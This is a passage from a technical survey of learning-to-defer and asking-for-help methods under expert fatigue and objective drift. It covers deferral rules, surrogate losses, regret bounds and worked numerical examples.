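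Choosing which cases to defer can matter more than choosing when to defer. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on half the cases and 61% on the rest, while the expert is equally accurate on both halves. A system that defers only the harder half would be right about 91% of the time. The expert's fatigue would not change which cases to defer, because it matters only when the model's chance of being right falls between the expert's accuracy when tired (75%) and when rested (90%). The gain is smaller if the expert finds the same cases hard.

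### Learning when an expert tires

Methods for "learning to defer" train a model to answer cases and to decide which ones to hand over to an expert. Most assume that the expert's accuracy is fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops this assumption. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

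Let $y$ be the right label for input $x$, and $m_t$ the expert's answer at step $t$. With no fee, the best rule is to defer if

$$\Pr(m_t = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_k \Pr(y = k \mid x).$$

The left side changes with time, but the right side, the best possible model's chance of being right, does not.

A system can't easily learn this rule by minimizing its number of mistakes, because a small change in its parameters usually leaves that number unchanged. Mou and colleagues instead adapt a smooth substitute, or surrogate loss, that Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020. It treats "defer" as an extra label. If the network gives probability $p_y$ to the right label and $p_{\text{defer}}$ to deferring, the loss is

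$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m_t = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}},$$

where the second term counts only when the expert is right. If the expert is right with probability $a$, the expected loss is smallest when $p_{\text{defer}} = a/(1+a)$ and each label's probability is its true probability divided by $1+a$. Deferring then has the highest probability exactly when the rule recommends it. In the worked case, a fresh expert gives 0.47 for deferring and 0.42 for the likeliest label. By the end of the shift, the values are 0.43 and 0.46.

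One version of the method learns a separate deferral score for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and also receives an input recording whether the expert was right in the latest case where this is known. In training, this input updates after every step. Once the model is in use, it updates only after deferred cases.

The table compares both versions with a standard method that ignores time. The chest X-ray scores are AUROCs, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

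| Test | Standard | Separate scores | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, annotator 454 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Everyday images, annotator 1004 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Everyday images, annotator 54 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Chest X-rays, general cohort | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency cohort | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech, expert declines | 90.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
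| Hate speech, expert warms up, then tires | 91.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Hate speech, expert improves with practice | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.9 |

The experts in these tests were simulated. For the everyday images (from the CIFAR-10 dataset), their accuracy followed that of real annotators, and the gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' own answers. For the X-rays (from CheXpert), the researchers took the pattern from a study of radiologists' fatigue but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart.

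Most of the gain came from knowing the expert's usual schedule. On the everyday images, withholding all feedback about the expert's results reduced the recurrent version's accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it added only 0.58 points when annotator 454's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. The evidence for tracking unexpected changes in an expert is therefore much weaker than for planning around familiar ones.

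A system that has stopped deferring also can't detect when the expert's performance recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check, much as an abstaining learner must sometimes test itself.

Their simulated experts tire with time, whether or not they receive any cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead makes accuracy depend on how many cases the expert has already handled, so saving the expert for later can help. Suppose the expert's accuracy starts at 90% and falls by 0.15 points with each case she handles. The model is right on 80% of the 100 morning cases and 60% of the 100 afternoon cases. A system that defers whenever the expert is currently better would send her 67 morning cases and all the afternoon ones. That would give about 16 more right answers than the model alone, compared with 22 or 23 more if the system saved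 her for the afternoon.

### When the objective moves too

Mou and colleagues assume that the expert changes while the task stays fixed. Under reward drift, the task changes too, and a model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Suppose the expert tires as in the first example, but the model's accuracy also falls from 80% to 70% over her work shift. She is then more accurate than the model throughout. A system that still uses the 80% figure will stop deferring to her after two-thirds of the shift and lose almost 6 points of accuracy in the last third.

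Drift can also distort the expert's record. Suppose a platform changes its rules on abusive posts, which reverses the right label for 20% of them. A moderator who was right 90% of the time adopts the new rules immediately and remains as accurate, but the platform still checks answers against the old rules. If mistakes are equally common on all posts, the moderator's measured accuracy falls to 74%, because their answers match the old labels on 90% of the unchanged posts but only 10% of the reversed ones.

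| | Moderator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the new rules | 90% | 68% |
| Measured accuracy, using the old rules | 74% | 80% |

The system would stop deferring to the moderator because she has kept up with the change. If she had kept applying the old rules, her true accuracy would be 74%. Her lead over the model would have shrunk from 10 points to 6, so consulting her would no longer be worth a fee equal to 8% of the loss from a wrong answer.

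*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows both the experts' accuracy and their availability to change. The system receives feedback only on whether the answer it used was right, and it picks an action at random in a small share of rounds so it can detect when an expert recovers. Its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, but this is a form of static regret because the benchmark is the best single linear rule in hindsight. The labels must also follow one fixed distribution given the recorded situation. Dang and colleagues argue that deferral would otherwise be ill-posed, because an expert's reliability must be measured against a consistent standard.

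That seems too strong. A system needs a correct answer to check against at each step, but the answer can change from one step to the next. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, study forecasting, where the target moves and the system sees its true value after every round. The system consults an expert when her expected squared error plus the fee is less than its own expected squared error. For a target $Y$ and an expert's forecast $H$, this expected error is

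$$(\text{mean of } H - \text{mean of } Y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(H) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y).$$

The covariance measures how closely the expert's forecasts follow the target's movements. Under drift, a biased expert who follows these movements can be more useful than an unbiased one who doesn't. Suppose the target has a variance of 4, so a system that forecasts its mean has an expected error of 4. An expert whose forecasts are 1 too high on average, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3, has an expected error of 3. Another expert is right on average and has a variance of 1, but her forecasts are unrelated to the target's movements, so her expected error is 5.

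The system learns these relationships from an archive that contains every expert's past forecasts, so consulting one expert also improves its estimates for the others. On three real datasets, it had a lower average cost than eight competing methods. Its regret guarantee holds even if the best choice changes every round, but requires an accurate model of how the target and the experts change. It also requires observing the target, which a system that serves a person's changing values may never do.

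### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

An expert is especially valuable when one bad action can do permanent damage. Liaw and Plaut's learner in the previous section had to try actions to find out whether they were safe, but a learner with a mentor can ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. If it takes an action that is 99.9% safe each time, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

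The learner never sees the payoffs and can only ask a mentor, who shows what she would do. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The aim is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks to approach zero as the run gets longer.

Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which lets the learner reuse advice in similar situations. If $\mu_t(x, a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ for input $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

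$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This alone is not enough. The inputs can be divided into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, $L$ is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and each wrong guess carries an average 0.000025 risk of catastrophe. With about 450,000 wrong guesses, the learner has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

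The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The learner gives each policy in the class a weight, asks the mentor for an action at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. Before taking an action, it also asks the mentor if the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor recommended that action. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

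Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to MDPs where the learner must also earn reward. They compare the learner's rewards with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. A learner that gets stuck in a bad state early on therefore keeps adding regret for the rest of the run. With $n$-dimensional inputs, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

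$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

so the average regret and the share of questions both approach zero. For one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, this is about 32,000 questions, or 3% of rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten dimensions it is more than half of all rounds.

Drift breaks the assumption that the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ is fixed. The 2024 paper lets the payoffs vary between rounds but requires the mentor to always give the same answer to the same input. If the reward drifts and the mentor doesn't adapt, the learner may still have low regret, because it does nearly as well as a mentor who is now wrong. If the mentor does adapt, her old answers become misleading, and the learner may apply them without asking again. The 2025 paper also fixes the reward function in its MDPs.

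### An advisor who only has to be safe

A learner whose benchmark is its mentor's performance has no guarantee of doing better than the mentor. In delegative reinforcement learning, the benchmark is instead the best possible policy, and the agent can either act or let an advisor act for it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) assumes that the advisor never takes an action that permanently lowers the achievable long-run reward, and that she always has at least some minimum probability ε of choosing a nearly optimal action.

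The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals it picks one at random, favouring the more probable, and plans as if it were true. It takes a planned action only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Since the advisor never takes irrecoverable actions, any action that passes this test is safe. If no action passes, the agent delegates to the advisor and uses the advisor's choice to update its beliefs.

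Each delegation gives the agent information about which hypothesis is true, so it needs few of them. If it drops hypotheses whose probability falls below some cutoff, the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N$ divided by the product of ε and the cutoff, apart from unlikely cases where it drops the true hypothesis. Over about $n$ steps, the regret is of order $n^{3/4}$. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses a similar idea, in which a mentor guides exploration but needn't be close to optimal.

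Kosoy calls the requirements on the advisor unrealistic for humans, since the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. A drifting reward would add two more problems. First, all the hypotheses share one fixed reward function, so the agent can treat an action as safe because the advisor once took it safely, but with drift that action could become unsafe. Second, the agent discards hypotheses permanently, and a discarded one might fit the rewards later. The agent sees its rewards, but this information comes too late if it has already taken an irreversible action.

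### How often must a learner keep asking?

Under steady drift, the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help can't approach zero. Suppose an answer stays reliable for $k$ rounds and the learner has no other source of information. If it goes longer than that without asking, it has to act on an answer that is no longer reliable. It therefore needs at least about $T/k$ questions in $T$ rounds. With the safe period of 150 rounds from the previous section, this is about 6,700 questions in a million rounds. If the learner faces 15 kinds of situation and advice about one doesn't help with the others, it has to ask in a tenth of all rounds.

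It may be worth asking more often than this minimum. Suppose each question costs $q$, an answer brings the learner fully up to date, and its loss then grows by δ per round. Asking every $k$ rounds has an average cost per round of about

$$\frac{q}{k} + \frac{\delta k}{2},$$

which is smallest at $k = \sqrt{2q/\delta}$. With $q = 0.2$ and δ = 0.001, the learner should ask every 20 rounds, for an average cost of 0.02 a round.

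The guarantees for mentors and advisors avoid this limit because the answers a learner gets from them stay valid. The rate of questions can also approach zero if the drift slows down. If the total drift stays at 1 over $T$ rounds, then δ is $1/T$ and the best number of questions grows as $\sqrt{T}$. With $q = 0.2$, the learner would ask about 500 questions in 100,000 rounds and about 1,600 in a million.

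### Cost, delay and outdated experts

The main argument for deferring under drift is that the expert may know the current objective. Her answers can reveal a change that affects only the reward, which a world model's error would not show. If the objective is to satisfy a particular user, that user may be the best available expert, although her judgements can drift and the system can influence them.

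Experts are expensive, but including their fee in the deferral rule prevents the system from paying for advice that isn't worth it. In one test by Montreuil and colleagues, their system went from always consulting an expert to never doing so as they varied the fee. A high fee doesn't make the system's own answers better, so if the model has become unreliable and the expert is too expensive, the system should compare the losses from answering and deferring with the loss from abstaining.

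Advice can also arrive late. If the safe period is 150 rounds and an answer takes 50 rounds to arrive, the system has only 100 rounds to use it, so it must ask at least once every 100 rounds instead of every 150. If the expert takes longer than the safe period, her answers are out of date when they arrive. Delay matters less if the system only needs to know how reliable the expert is. In Mou and colleagues' tests on everyday images, delivering her results every 10 steps instead of immediately lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

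Expert fatigue is a reason to limit deferral, and the methods above can do this when given a model of how the expert tires. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* sets lower and upper limits on the expert's workload and, during training, increases the penalty for deferring when the system exceeds the upper limit.

An outdated expert is harder to deal with, but her answers may still contain useful information. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proposes a system that learns to correct an expert's answers. For example, if a forecaster relying on last year's habits always predicts 10 units too few, the system can add 10. The theory assumes that one fixed formula gives the best correction for each expert in every context. If the forecaster's error grows each month, the formula would need the date, or some other sign of that growth, among its inputs.

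Such corrections also require the system to find out what the right answers were. If the model and the expert both learned from the same outdated guidelines, they may agree on almost every case, and asking the expert more often would make the system more confident in the old objective. It would do better to consult someone who learned the task more recently, or the people who set the objective.
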